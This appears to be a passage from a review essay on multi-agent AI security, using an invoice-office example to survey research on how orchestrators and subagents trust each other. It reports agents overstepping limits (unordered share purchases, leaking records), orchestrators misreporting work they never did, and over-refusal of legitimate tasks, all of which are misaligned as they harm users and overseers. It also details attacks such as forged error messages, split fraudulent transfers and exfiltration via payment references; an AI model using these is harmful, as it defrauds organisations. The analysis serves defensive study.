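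An attacker may only need to claim such authority. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain et al., 2025), a set of attacks for testing multi-agent systems, defines impersonation as adding a false statement that the request comes from a trusted figure, such as "As requested by the admin". *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes how one kind of label, the displayed model name, can also mislead the orchestrator about its subagents.

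Not every test found an effect of rank. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm between 80% and 88% of the time, and compliance did not rise steadily with the authority behind the norm. The models complied about as often when told that a few people had casually mentioned the norm as when senior management ordered it. Rank may matter more when an agent has a reason to refuse. If agents already follow nearly any harmless-looking suggestion, a senior title can't increase compliance much.

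Agents often comply with people who have no authority over them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, and refused mainly when a request looked openly suspicious. One such request led an agent to disclose 124 email records. Another agent became suspicious of a request to organise a meeting and refused it, but revealed the other person's private email address while doing so.

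*Belief in Authority* (2026) offers an explanation based on conversations between agents, including some running the older model GPT-4o. Agents in authoritative roles held their positions, while ordinary agents readily changed theirs. This pattern would look like deference to rank even if ordinary agents yielded to anyone who persisted. If this explanation is right, relabelling an orchestrator as a peer would do little to reduce its influence as long as it kept repeating its orders.

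*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) points out that a worker agent in its experiment would face no penalty for ignoring the manager's orders. Any obedience therefore has to come from how the model responds to the text, not from fear of punishment.

### What happens inside the receiving agent

*TrustMI* (2026) examines that response inside the model. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and researchers can sometimes find a pattern in them, called a direction, that corresponds to a particular quality. *TrustMI* identifies a direction for trust and strengthens or weakens it while the model reads messages from users and tools, without changing the messages.

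In one example, a user asks OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for help laundering money. The model refuses when the trust direction is at normal strength, but when it is turned up, the model reads the relevant email and makes three transfers. Recognising an attack and refusing it seem to be partly separate steps. In another example, the model notices that an instruction in a calendar entry is not part of the user's request, but deletes a file anyway. In the malware experiment, several models recognised that the user's command was malicious and still ran it.

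The examples show that an internal change can turn refusal into compliance. They do not prove that the pattern represents trust alone, since a general increase in willingness to comply could look much the same. *TrustMI* did not test messages between agents, but these usually reach the receiving model as user messages or tool output, so a similar mechanism could well apply.

A subagent may also stop refusing for reasons unrelated to trust. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied CoAct-1, a system in which an orchestrator directs an agent that operates a computer screen. The screen agent always refused the test instructions when it worked alone but almost never refused them inside the system. The orchestrator made nearly all of the refusals, before it delegated any work. The screen agent probably stops refusing because the orchestrator divides a harmful task into steps that look harmless,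 such as opening a file or clicking a button. The screen agent provides almost no second check if an attacker takes over the orchestrator.

### Whether agents should learn to doubt one another

Developers could train models to be more sceptical of other agents. None of these studies tried that, though several offer indirect evidence. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn a fixed ranking of fewer than five levels of authority, and that it is unclear whether they can handle more. A system might need to distinguish its own orchestrator, an outside company's orchestrator and an ordinary peer. If messages from all three arrive in the "user" role, the model has to infer the difference from the text, which an attacker may have written.

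Explicit warnings do help. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* reports that adding an instruction to resist pressure made agents substantially more likely to keep to a rule when a manager later ordered them to break it. Developers could try this without training a new model, since it only changes the prompt. But the instruction would have the same weaknesses as any other rule that exists only as text.

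Besides judging other agents better, agents would need to know how to act on those judgements. In the negotiations studied in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a group of agents included one adversary, and an acceptable deal was always available without its vote. In one set-up, a Grok model correctly identified the adversary in at least 91% of assessments, yet the honest agents often failed to agree. Guidance on how to use their trust judgements raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Training an agent to recognise a suspicious orchestrator would similarly have to teach it what to do next, such as asking another agent for confirmation or alerting a person.

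Caution can also leave legitimate work unfinished. In browser tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused legitimate tasks that users had delegated to it, such as creating an account with the details provided or posting a product review, which noticeably reduced the number of harmless tasks it completed. The tests did not isolate doubt about other agents, so they give no reliable estimate of how much legitimate work that doubt would block. Even a low rate of wrongful refusals matters in routine work. If the payments agent wrongly refused 5% of the invoice office's forty daily payments, two suppliers would go unpaid every day, and the finance manager would soon be tempted to tell the agent to stop questioning payment requests.

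Being sceptical would help the payments agent least against a well-made fraud. If the amount is ordinary and the supplier is familiar, the agent has no good reason to refuse the fraudulent payment and approve the other thirty-nine.

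## How attackers gain the orchestrator's trust or control

A fraudster who can get the orchestrator to order a payment doesn't need to deceive the payments agent. The fraudster doesn't need direct access to the orchestrator either, because the orchestrator decides what to do next based on its subagents' reports, and at least one subagent usually reads material from strangers. The attacker sometimes controls the subagent, but an uncompromised subagent can also pass the attack on without detecting it.

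### Errors that redirect the work

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between the data and the metadata that agents exchange. Data is the content the user wants, such as the text of a web page. Metadata is the information the system uses to run itself, such as error messages and reports that a step is finished. The orchestrator relies on metadata to choose which agent to call next, so an attacker who can fake an error can influence that choice. The paper calls this control-flow hijacking, because control flow is the order in which a program's steps run.

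Their simplest attack uses a file that the victim has saved, perhaps from an email:

1. The user asks the system to show what is in the file.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent.
3. The file's text imitates an error message, which claims that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The file-reading agent reports this as the result of its attempt.
4. The orchestrator looks for a way round the error and tells a code-execution agent to run the file.
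5. The program inside the file connects to the attacker's computer and hands over control.

When a step failed, the orchestrator tried something else, as developers want it to. The file-reading agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it passes on the stranger's text and the orchestrator trusts that text as much as it trusts the agent.

In the invoice office, an attacker could send a PDF whose text imitates a processing error in which the supplier's record is out of date and someone must update the bank details before the invoice will load. The text doesn't need to mention a payment. The mail reader reports the error to the orchestrator, which has the ledger agent make the update and then handles the invoice as usual.

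Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the main test, the user asked about a web page, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the system then ran the attacker's program.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
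| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% |

The published averages run from 45% to 64%. But for AutoGen, they match the model-by-model results of the test with local files, so the averages for the two tests seem to have been swapped. Averages calculated from the web results run from 49% to 77%.

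The effect is clearest with GPT-4o, which never ran the malicious program when a user asked for it directly, but systems using GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. Three older prompt-injection templates almost never worked on the same systems, though this comparison is weaker evidence because a better injection might also have worked.

The attack also worked when AutoGen called its agents in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing between them, so removing the orchestrator's discretion isn't enough to prevent it. Each agent could still see part of what the others had reported.

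In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code (the data), but then reported success in the metadata. The orchestrator acted on the metadata and ordered the code to run.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are now old models, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The method is still easy to reproduce. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* explains working demonstrations that the security company Trail of Bits released in July 2025. One of them spreads the attack over two page visits. The first page gets a web-browsing agent to save a false user preference for passing any code it finds to the code-execution agent without asking. Later the user sends the browsing agent to a page about birds that contains some code, and the agent passes the code on. A filter that examined only the bird page would find no instruction to block.

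In another demonstration, a security check covers a web page's content but not its address, so the attacker puts the instruction in the address. Trail of Bits concludes that developers should put security checks in the orchestration software, outside any model, and treat every agent as possibly compromised. The demonstrations show that these attacks are possible but provide no success rates.

### Trust laundering

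Text can also gain authority without a fake error. In *Weird Machine Compositors*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe "trust laundering", in which each step of a process handles its input as if it were as trustworthy as the step's own surroundings. Security engineers call a record that data came from outside "taint". If every step drops the taint, an outsider's text is eventually treated like the company's own data, although no step explicitly marked it as trusted.

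Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security follow a customer enquiry through four steps. First, a public form takes a name, an email address and a question from anyone on the internet, and the software treats this text as untrusted. A code step then adds information to the enquiry, and the result counts as workflow data. A formatting step turns it into a reply, which counts as processed data. Finally, an email step sends the reply using the company's stored credentials, as a fully trusted action. The visitor's words reach the company's email account without the software checking their origin at any of the three handovers.

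The researchers found a real flaw of this kind in n8n, a program for automating office work that more than 230,000 organisations use. A form in n8n can thank visitors by name on its second page. The software first inserted the name as plain text, then searched the finished page for expressions in double curly brackets and ran them as code. This would have been safe if the page had contained only the company's own expressions, but a visitor without an account could type one into the name box, and n8n would run it. By also exploiting another flaw that let expressions escape their restrictions, an attacker could take over the server and decrypt every password and key stored there. An auditor who examined either step alone would have found nothing wrong. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the second step, which turned out to be unnecessary.

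n8n's expressions follow fixed rules, and Cohen and Fogel leave open whether the same analysis holds when one of the steps is a language model. A model might notice that something is odd and refuse to pass it on. It might also launder text more thoroughly than n8n does, because it rewords what it passes on. In the invoice office, once the ledger agent has put a stranger's account number on file, the payments agent sees only the company's own record. Rules that keep a message's origin attached to it are one possible remedy.

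### False identity

An attacker who controls a subagent has more options than one who can only write a web page. The orchestrator must choose which subagents to use, and often has little information about them beyond their own descriptions. The security company LevelBlue points out that an orchestrator using the Agent-to-Agent protocol picks agents based only on these descriptions, called agent cards, so a rogue agent can get tasks by exaggerating its skills.

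TrustFork, the benchmark in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tests how much such labels matter. It has 1,890 tasks, from 30 scenarios with 63 variations each. In every task, the orchestrator has four subagents. Three work for the user, and the fourth has a private goal that leads it to ignore risks, carry out an attack hidden in the material, or try to gain authority, depending on the task. The orchestrator can't open or change files, so it has to choose a subagent for everything.

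Each subagent has a label that may show its model, its tier (top or cheaper), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The labels are true in some tasks, false in others, and hidden in the rest. In one scenario, the user wants to free disk space with a cleaning program, but the program deletes too much. An outside subagent falsely labelled as part of the orchestrator's family gets permission to run the program, while a subagent that does belong to that family only inspects it. The orchestrator asks for a check after the files have been deleted.

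The researchers ran the tasks on 16 systems, each combining one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses, and obtained 27,826 valid runs. The main results cover different sets of cases:

| Result | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator still acted on the risky subagent's response | Runs in which other evidence contradicted that response, averaged over the 16 systems | 72.0% |
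| A safer response was available | Tasks in which the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, on the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness | 84.0% |
| The safer response decided the outcome | The same tasks | 25.0% |

The 72.0% figure measures how often a subagent kept its authority after the orchestrator had received evidence against it, not how often orchestrators went wrong across all tasks. When orchestrators could choose whom to consult, 73.2% of tasks on the OpenCode systems produced no evidence against any subagent. Across all 16 systems, the researchers list 760 runs, or 2.7%, in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. The 72.0% is also an average that gives every system equal weight, however few contradicted runs it had.

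On that measure, the systems ranged from 48.0% to 100%. The two Kimi models failed to act on warnings most often, at 92.0% and 100%, yet under OpenCode their runs ended with the least damage, so an auditor who looked only at damage would have rated them the safest. Together, the 84.0% and 25.0% figures mean that the orchestrator followed the safer advice in about three out of every ten tasks where it had that advice.

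False family labels changed which responses the orchestrator obtained. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The effect on the system's actions was smaller. The risky response governed them in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. The labels may not explain all of these differences, because the models behind the labels also change in the paper's paired examples.

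### Why proving identity did not help

The researchers tested three defences, using Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. In attestation, the most obvious defence against false labels, the harness compares each subagent's model with a trusted record and rejects any mismatch. In anonymisation, it replaces the labels with the letters A to D and removes model names from the responses. In the third, it blocks each change to the files until the subagent has made a fresh check. The table shows how much harm remained at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100.

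| Harness | No defence | Attested labels | Hidden labels | Check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.6 |

Harm rose with attestation under all three harnesses, though the change under OpenClaw is too small to matter. Attestation proves which model a subagent runs, but the danger lay in the subagent's private instructions, which can be bad even when the model is genuine. Attestation therefore gave the orchestrator a reason for confidence unrelated to whether the advice was safe. The researchers give a similar explanation, that attestation keeps the label in view and makes it more credible.

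Hiding the labels improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure, and the orchestrator overlooked fewer security risks, but final harm decreased with only one harness. The compulsory check has an obvious weakness in that it requires a subagent to look at the evidence but not to act on it. It also increased the time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. None of the three defences reduced harm everywhere, and results from one orchestrator model can't show which would work best with others.

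### Claimed authority

A subagent can claim a larger role without lying about its identity. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers systems whose subagents belong to different companies, such as a phone assistant that coordinates agents from several apps. A delivery company might want its agent to help handle the user's payments and messages too, to gain data or business. In a show-up attack, such an agent persuades the orchestrator to involve it in tasks outside its assigned role.

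The researchers built a simulated system with one orchestrator, nine subagents and 188 tasks. The attacker waits until the user needs it for something legitimate and attaches its claim to that work. The user then makes two to four ordinary requests, and the attack succeeds on a request outside the attacker's role if the orchestrator consults the attacker before delegating or sends the work through it. The attacker could use six strategies:

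- It simply claims that its role has grown.
- It invents records of earlier tasks that supposedly went through it.
- It pretends that its own task is unfinished and that the user's next requests are part of it.
- It misleads honest subagents into recommending it.
- It has accomplices that refuse any work the orchestrator sends them directly.
- It refers the orchestrator to a web page, written by the attacker, that confirms its new role.

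The next table gives the results for each orchestrator model after one attack by Qwen3.8-Flash. The first three strategies use only the attacker's own messages, and the rest also involve other agents. The fall in task success is in percentage points.

| Orchestrator | Success, attacker alone | Fall in task success | Success, with other agents | Fall in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73% | 11 | 67% | 22 |
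| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 2 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 58% | 3 | 59% | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 56% | 4 | 51% | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39% | 4 | 40% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32% | 2 | 33% | 12 |

GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong model for agent work, was the easiest to persuade. When the attacker worked alone and succeeded, it was almost always put in charge of passing the work to other agents. When other agents were involved, the attacker more often became an adviser. An unnecessary adviser has much less power than an agent that controls the system, but it can still expose private information and sway the orchestrator's choices. Gemini-3.6-Flash completed almost as many tasks as usual, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything, while GPT-5.6-Sol's user might have noticed more failures.

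False evidence often worked much better than a bare claim. When every agent used Gemini-3.6-Flash, the bare claim succeeded 16% of the time, while invented records succeeded 99% of the time. The records worked even though they came from the subagent that stood to gain from them and the orchestrator had been present for the real history. Recommendations from misled colleagues worked 97% of the time, but refusals by accomplices worked only 19% of the time. On GLM-5.3, however, the bare claim worked best, at 80%.

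The effect can outlast the attack. In one run of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, the attacker made nine attempts, the last at task 63. The attack's success rate over the latest 15 ordinary tasks was then around 20% to 30%. It rose to about 67% near task 80 because the system had saved the attacker's claims in memory and kept using them. It later fell as ordinary work accumulated, but not to zero. With only one run, the delayed rise matters more than the exact figures. A company that removed the attacker's messages at task 63 but left the claims in memory would have seen the problem get worse.

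Zhang and colleagues also tried warning the orchestrator, in its standing instructions, not to accept other agents' claims to authority. For GPT-5.6-Sol, this cut the success rate of the bare claim from 83% to 26%, but it hardly affected the pretence of an unfinished task. Forcing all assignments to go through the orchestrator stopped misled agents from putting the attacker in charge, but the orchestrator still consulted the attacker in more than 85% of cases for the two models tested. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, and it made Qwen3.8-Flash more vulnerable to the pretence of an unfinished task.

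### Two cases in products and protocols

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests, called tickets. Its AI agents can find and recruit one another when one of them can't finish a job alone. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, found that a low-ranking user could exploit this. In his test, the user wrote a ticket and put instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the contents of another ticket, which the user had no right to see, into this one, and to find other agents if it couldn't do this itself.

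Nothing happened until an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise, so it called another that could edit records. Because the agents ran with the administrator's permissions, they could open the confidential ticket and copy its contents into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user administrator rights.

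The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings that November. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. By default, the software groups agents that serve the same chat channel into one team and lets them discover each other, which many administrators don't realise. The attack works only if the agents' tools can act without a person's approval. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for powerful tools and splitting agents into small teams. It also sells a product that monitors these agents, but its account of the default settings doesn't depend on that product.

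The other case involves agents in different organisations. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described "agent session smuggling" in October 2025. In the first demonstration, a user asks a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant delegates the request to an outside research agent. The Agent-to-Agent protocol lets the two hold a conversation, so the research agent can ask questions before it answers. The questions look like requests for clarification, and by answering them the assistant gradually reveals its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier messages. In the second demonstration, the research agent adds requirements to the job, and the assistant buys ten shares that the user never ordered. The user gets the news summary but sees none of the exchange in an ordinary chat window.

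In this arrangement the outside agent is the subagent, yet it gives the orders. Unlike a web page, it can also adapt to each reply. Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol and had not seen criminals use the technique. It considers the risk lower when one company controls all the agents, though the ServiceNow case shows that a single company's system can have a similar weakness.

### Authority that evidence does not take back

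Orchestrators accept unsupported reports even without an attack. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined 147 recorded runs of AI agents on ordinary research and programming tasks. All the runs had received a perfect score for security. In one run, the orchestrator planned four searches but gave its final answer at the second step without doing any of them. In another, an agent described what "our search_agent" had found, but the log contains no search.

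Bappy and colleagues trace such failures to missing checks between agents. Common frameworks recognise an agent by its place in the sequence, so they accept any response from that place as the agent's, even on a second attempt after an error. When a planning agent reports that a task is complete, the orchestrator accepts the report without checking it. Their own attacks on a simulated system are harder to interpret, because the attack they call the most effective has the lowest reported success rates.

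In all these cases, content gets its authority from a name or a channel. The forged error carried weight because it came from the file-reading agent, and the stranger's ticket did because an administrator's agent was reading it. Evidence about the content could in principle remove that authority, but it often doesn't reach the orchestrator in time. In TrustFork, a safer response reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode and 20.0% under OpenClaw. In one OpenClaw run, a subagent began to inspect a malicious program, but a usage limit kept the result from reaching the orchestrator, and another subagent then installed the program.

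Even when the evidence reaches the orchestrator, the timing of its correction matters. With all four subagents consulted, the risk carried through in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. If the invoice office's ledger agent objects to a new bank account ten minutes after the transfer, the money has gone. The orchestrator will still accept the mail reader's next report, because the role table contains no instruction to stop.

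## What a compromised orchestrator can do, and how far the damage spreads

Suppose the fraudster's email has worked and the fraudster now controls the invoice office's orchestrator. The orchestrator still has no tool for moving money, only the ordinary powers of its job. Kavathekar and colleagues say central orchestrators bring accountability because every decision passes through one agent that keeps a record of progress. But the orchestrator writes that record itself, so this accountability is lost once the orchestrator is compromised.

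### Six powers and their abuse

Splitting a task into parts can hide its purpose. Suppose the fraudster wants $88,000 and has already got a false account onto the paper supplier's record. The payments agent might refuse a single transfer of that size. The orchestrator could instead order twenty transfers of $4,400 over a working week, and four a day would look normal among the office's usual forty. If the harness starts a fresh conversation for each order, the payments agent never sees the total. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a hacking group that has already used this method, dividing a cyber campaign among subagents to get past their safeguards, and concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

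The orchestrator also chooses which agent does each task, so it can send a question to an agent that can't answer it properly. For example, the ledger agent can check an invoice's bank account against the supplier's record, but the mail reader can look only at the email. If the orchestrator asks the mail reader whether the account is correct, the mail reader truthfully confirms that it is the account on the invoice. The orchestrator can then record that a subagent has confirmed the account. If an orchestrator can create new subagents, as it can by default in Anthropic's product, it can also write the instructions for the agent that checks its work.

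Withholding context can be as effective as lying. Suppose the ledger agent reports that the purchase order matches but the bank account does not. The orchestrator passes on only the match, so the payments agent receives a true but incomplete statement. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the accidental version of this problem by damaging messages between agents to imitate communication faults. When part of a message was missing and the task failed, 76.2% of the failures were silent, with no immediate sign of trouble from the system. When the message with the final evidence never arrived, none of the failures was silent. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three fields it should have required.

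The orchestrator can also give the other agents a false assurance. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that a comment claiming a bug had been fixed could get faulty code past the other agents in all six systems they studied. In the invoice office, the equivalent would be a payment order marked "account verified".

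The orchestrator can combine its subagents' credentials to do things that none of them could do alone. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) models a system with a data agent, which can read public and private records, and a messenger agent, whose messages leave the company. An employee makes an ordinary request, and the orchestrator asks the data agent for public information, which contains an attacker's instruction. The orchestrator works the instruction into its plan, has the data agent fetch private records, and passes them to the messenger agent, which sends them out. The invoice office has no messenger, since the mail reader can't send mail, but bank transfers usually carry a short reference line. The orchestrator could get suppliers' bank details from the ledger agent and have the payments agent send them out in the reference lines of one-cent transfers, without either agent exceeding its permissions.

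The orchestrator also decides what to conclude from the subagents' answers. According to a formula from Bappy and colleagues, if the subagents return answers r₁ to rₘ and the system has no voting rule, the accepted result r* can be any single rₖ, so one bad subagent can determine the result. They found this pattern in 78 of their 147 recorded runs, though that count includes the run in which the orchestrator skipped its planned searches. With a compromised orchestrator, r* doesn't have to match any of the answers. For example, the ledger agent might report that two of five invoices duplicate ones the office has already paid, and the orchestrator could still record all five as cleared. A voting rule would help only if something other than the orchestrator counted the votes.

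A compromised orchestrator can hide all its other abuses through its power to report to the user. The reporting agent can summarise the orchestrator's account accurately and still mislead the finance manager. The evidence remains in the harness's log and on the bank statement, but the manager has no reason to look there. If nobody notices until the paper supplier complains about an unpaid bill a month later, four daily payments of $4,400 each will have cost the company $387,200 over 22 working days.

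### A reach calculation

An agent's reach is the set of agents, tools and data it can affect, directly or through others, when compromised. A simple calculation with invented numbers, counting only agents, compares the orchestrator's reach with a subagent's.

Suppose each of the four subagents obeys the orchestrator with probability 0.9. If an attacker compromises the orchestrator, the expected number of subagents misled is

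4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

If the attacker compromises the mail reader instead, the attack has to pass through the orchestrator. Suppose the orchestrator believes the mail reader with probability 0.2. When it does, the attack has misled the orchestrator and, on average, 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 of the other three subagents. The expected number of other agents misled is therefore

0.2 × (1 + 3 × 0.9) = 0.74.

If the orchestrator believes the mail reader with probability 0.7, the result is 2.59.

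More generally, let n be the number of subagents, p the probability that each obeys the orchestrator, and q the probability that the orchestrator believes a compromised subagent. The orchestrator's reach is np, and a subagent's is q(1 + (n − 1)p). In the invoice office, the orchestrator's reach is 4.9 times the mail reader's when q is 0.2, but only 1.4 times when q is 0.7. When subagents are this obedient, the ratio is close to 1/q, so it depends almost entirely on how readily the orchestrator believes them. If it believed everything, each subagent would have about as much reach as the orchestrator. The success of the show-up attacks suggests that a high q is quite realistic.

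The calculation assumes that a subagent can influence the others only through the orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* makes a similar assumption about its attacker, who can manipulate one subagent's context or label but needs the orchestrator's authority for every change to the files. The calculation also assumes that the subagents respond independently, so whether one obeys doesn't affect the chance that another does. Without independence, the average would still be 3.6, but the chance of a refusal would change. If the subagents are independent, all four obey with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so at least one refuses about a third of the time. If all four run on the same model and always respond alike, they all obey with probability 0.9, so refusals occur only a tenth of the time. A single refusal might alert the finance manager, so using the same model for every agent could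 remove a useful safeguard.

The figure of 0.74 also assumes only one attempt, but the mail reader reports to the orchestrator many times a day. If it makes ten independent attempts, each with a 0.2 chance of being believed, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Its expected reach is then about 3.3, almost as great as the orchestrator's.

Reach also measures how far a compromise can spread, not how much harm it can do. The payments agent and the mail reader have the same calculated reach, but a compromised payments agent can empty the bank account without misleading any other agent.

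### Attack success by role

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, measured how much an attacker's role matters. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, simulates five multi-agent systems, including a travel office, a financial newspaper and a small software company, and has 238 harmful actions, such as deleting a file or sending a phishing message. In each run, one agent keeps doing its normal job but has secret orders to get another agent to perform one of these actions. The researchers excluded cases in which the attacker already had the necessary tool.

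In the software company, the orchestrator is an agent called the CEO, and the other agents can communicate directly only with it. The table shows how often each attacker got each target to perform the harmful action.

| Attacker | CEO | Browser | "Files" | Programmer | Executer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | – | 100% | 72.4% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Designer | 66.7% | 66.7% | 17.2% | 22.2% | 50.0% |
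| Programmer | 66.7% | 66.7% | 10.3% | – | 0% |
| Reviewer | 66.7% | 33.3% | 13.8% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Tester | 0% | 33.3% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Browser | 0% | – | 10.3% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Number of actions (inferred) | 3 | 3 | 29 | 18 | 2 |

The browser agent manages local files, and the executer runs code. The company has no agent called "Files", so that column probably covers file operations that the researchers labelled separately. The numbers in the last row are the smallest that fit the published percentages, and they add up to the 55 actions implied by the system's overall results. By these counts, the CEO's perfect score against the browser covers only three actions and its zero against the executer only two, so neither result means much. Across the four targets other than the CEO, the CEO succeeded with 39 of 52 actions (75%) and the reviewer with 10 (19%).

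The breakdown by role is probably for agents running GPT-4.1, although it does not name the model. It implies average success rates of 28% for the software company, 46% for the newspaper and 51% for the travel office. The closest published averages are those for GPT-4.1, at 28%, 47% and 50%.

Nöther and colleagues suggest that the CEO succeeds because agents expect it to delegate work, while a dangerous request from a specialist seems out of place. Distance could also explain part of the gap, because the CEO can speak to the programmer directly, but the reviewer has to persuade the CEO to pass the request on. If a persuaded CEO is as effective as a compromised one, the pooled rates imply that the reviewer persuaded it about a quarter of the time (0.19 divided by 0.75). With these values in place of the invented ones, the invoice office's orchestrator would have a reach of 3.0 and the mail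 reader a reach of about 0.8. This rough estimate is close to the calculation with the more sceptical orchestrator.

Some subagents have much more influence over their superiors. In the newspaper, the writer got the editors to perform the harmful action 93.9% of the time, more often than the chief editor did (87.9%). This is probably because the editors' job is to approve the writer's text and pass it on, so a harmful sentence reaches them as part of an ordinary draft. The writer succeeded only 9.1% of the time against the image generator, which doesn't normally take work from it. In the travel office, the ticketing agent succeeded against the planner 88.9% of the time. The mail reader's relationship with its orchestrator is much like the writer's with the editors, so an estimate of 26% for how often the orchestrator believes it may be far too low.

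An orchestrator's power also depends on what it asks for. The travel planner succeeded 100% of the time against the weather agent and 76.9% against the messaging agent, but only 36.4% against the ticketing agent, which can spend money. Other agents succeeded 27.3% of the time against the ticketing agent, a difference of about one action in eleven.

Nöther and colleagues' conclusion that compromised agents are much more effective than prompt injections depends on how they count successes. They tried each agent in turn as the attacker and counted an action as achieved if any of them succeeded. By that measure, compromised agents achieved 82% of the actions on Llama-70b, against 64% for a malicious instruction added to the user's request. The average compromised agent succeeded only 52% of the time, and it did worse than the added instruction on all six models tested with both attacks. Much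 of the extra danger therefore seems to come from a few well-placed agents.

### Sound leaders and faulty leaders

Research on accidental errors seems to favour giving one agent control. Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies as the most resilient structure. They made one agent at a time faulty, by rewriting its instructions to cause subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Averaged over the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat groups whose agents all talk to one another, and 23.7 in chains.

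In these main tests, however, the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or a solver, so the tests measured how well a sound leader copes with a faulty subagent. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' success to leaders that see several answers to the same question and can discard a bad one.

Planners did more harm when they were faulty themselves. The researchers gave 50 maths problems to a system called AgentVerse, which solved 28% of them when none of its agents were faulty. They then made the solver faulty, either alone or together with another agent.

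| Faulty agents | Accuracy with rewritten instructions | Accuracy with altered messages |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Solver and critic | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Solver and planner | 2.0% | 12.0% |

Rewriting the critic's instructions made the system fail one more problem, while rewriting the planner's made it fail seven more, leaving one correct answer out of 50. Huang and colleagues explain that the planner sets the direction for the whole team, so the other agents cannot recover from its mistakes even when they work normally. When messages were altered instead, the faulty planner caused only one more failure than the faulty critic, so the kind of fault evidently matters as well as the role. A compromised orchestrator is more like a planner that consistently gives bad directions than one whose messages get garbled on the way.

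Huang and colleagues found a smaller difference in two programming systems. In one, accuracy was 25.3% with a fault in the agent that gives instructions and 29.3% with a fault in the agent that follows them. In the other, it was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. They attribute all four results to rewritten instructions, but the figures for the two lower-ranking agents match those they report elsewhere for altered messages. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rank because it may mix the two methods.

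Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the central position more directly in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They arranged seven agents in a star, with six outer agents connected only to the one in the centre. One agent ran GPT-4o-mini, and the six they call malicious ran the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The weaker agents had no malicious goal, so the experiment tested where to put one stronger agent among six weaker ones.

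| Task | Position of the better model | Agents correct at first | Agents correct after discussion | Questions the group got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | Centre | 34.3% | 94.3% | 9 of 10 |
| Safety questions | Outside | 22.9% | 34.3% | 1 of 10 |
| Maths | Centre | 64.3% | 87.1% | 9 of 10 |
| Maths | Outside | 71.4% | 74.3% | 8 of 10 |

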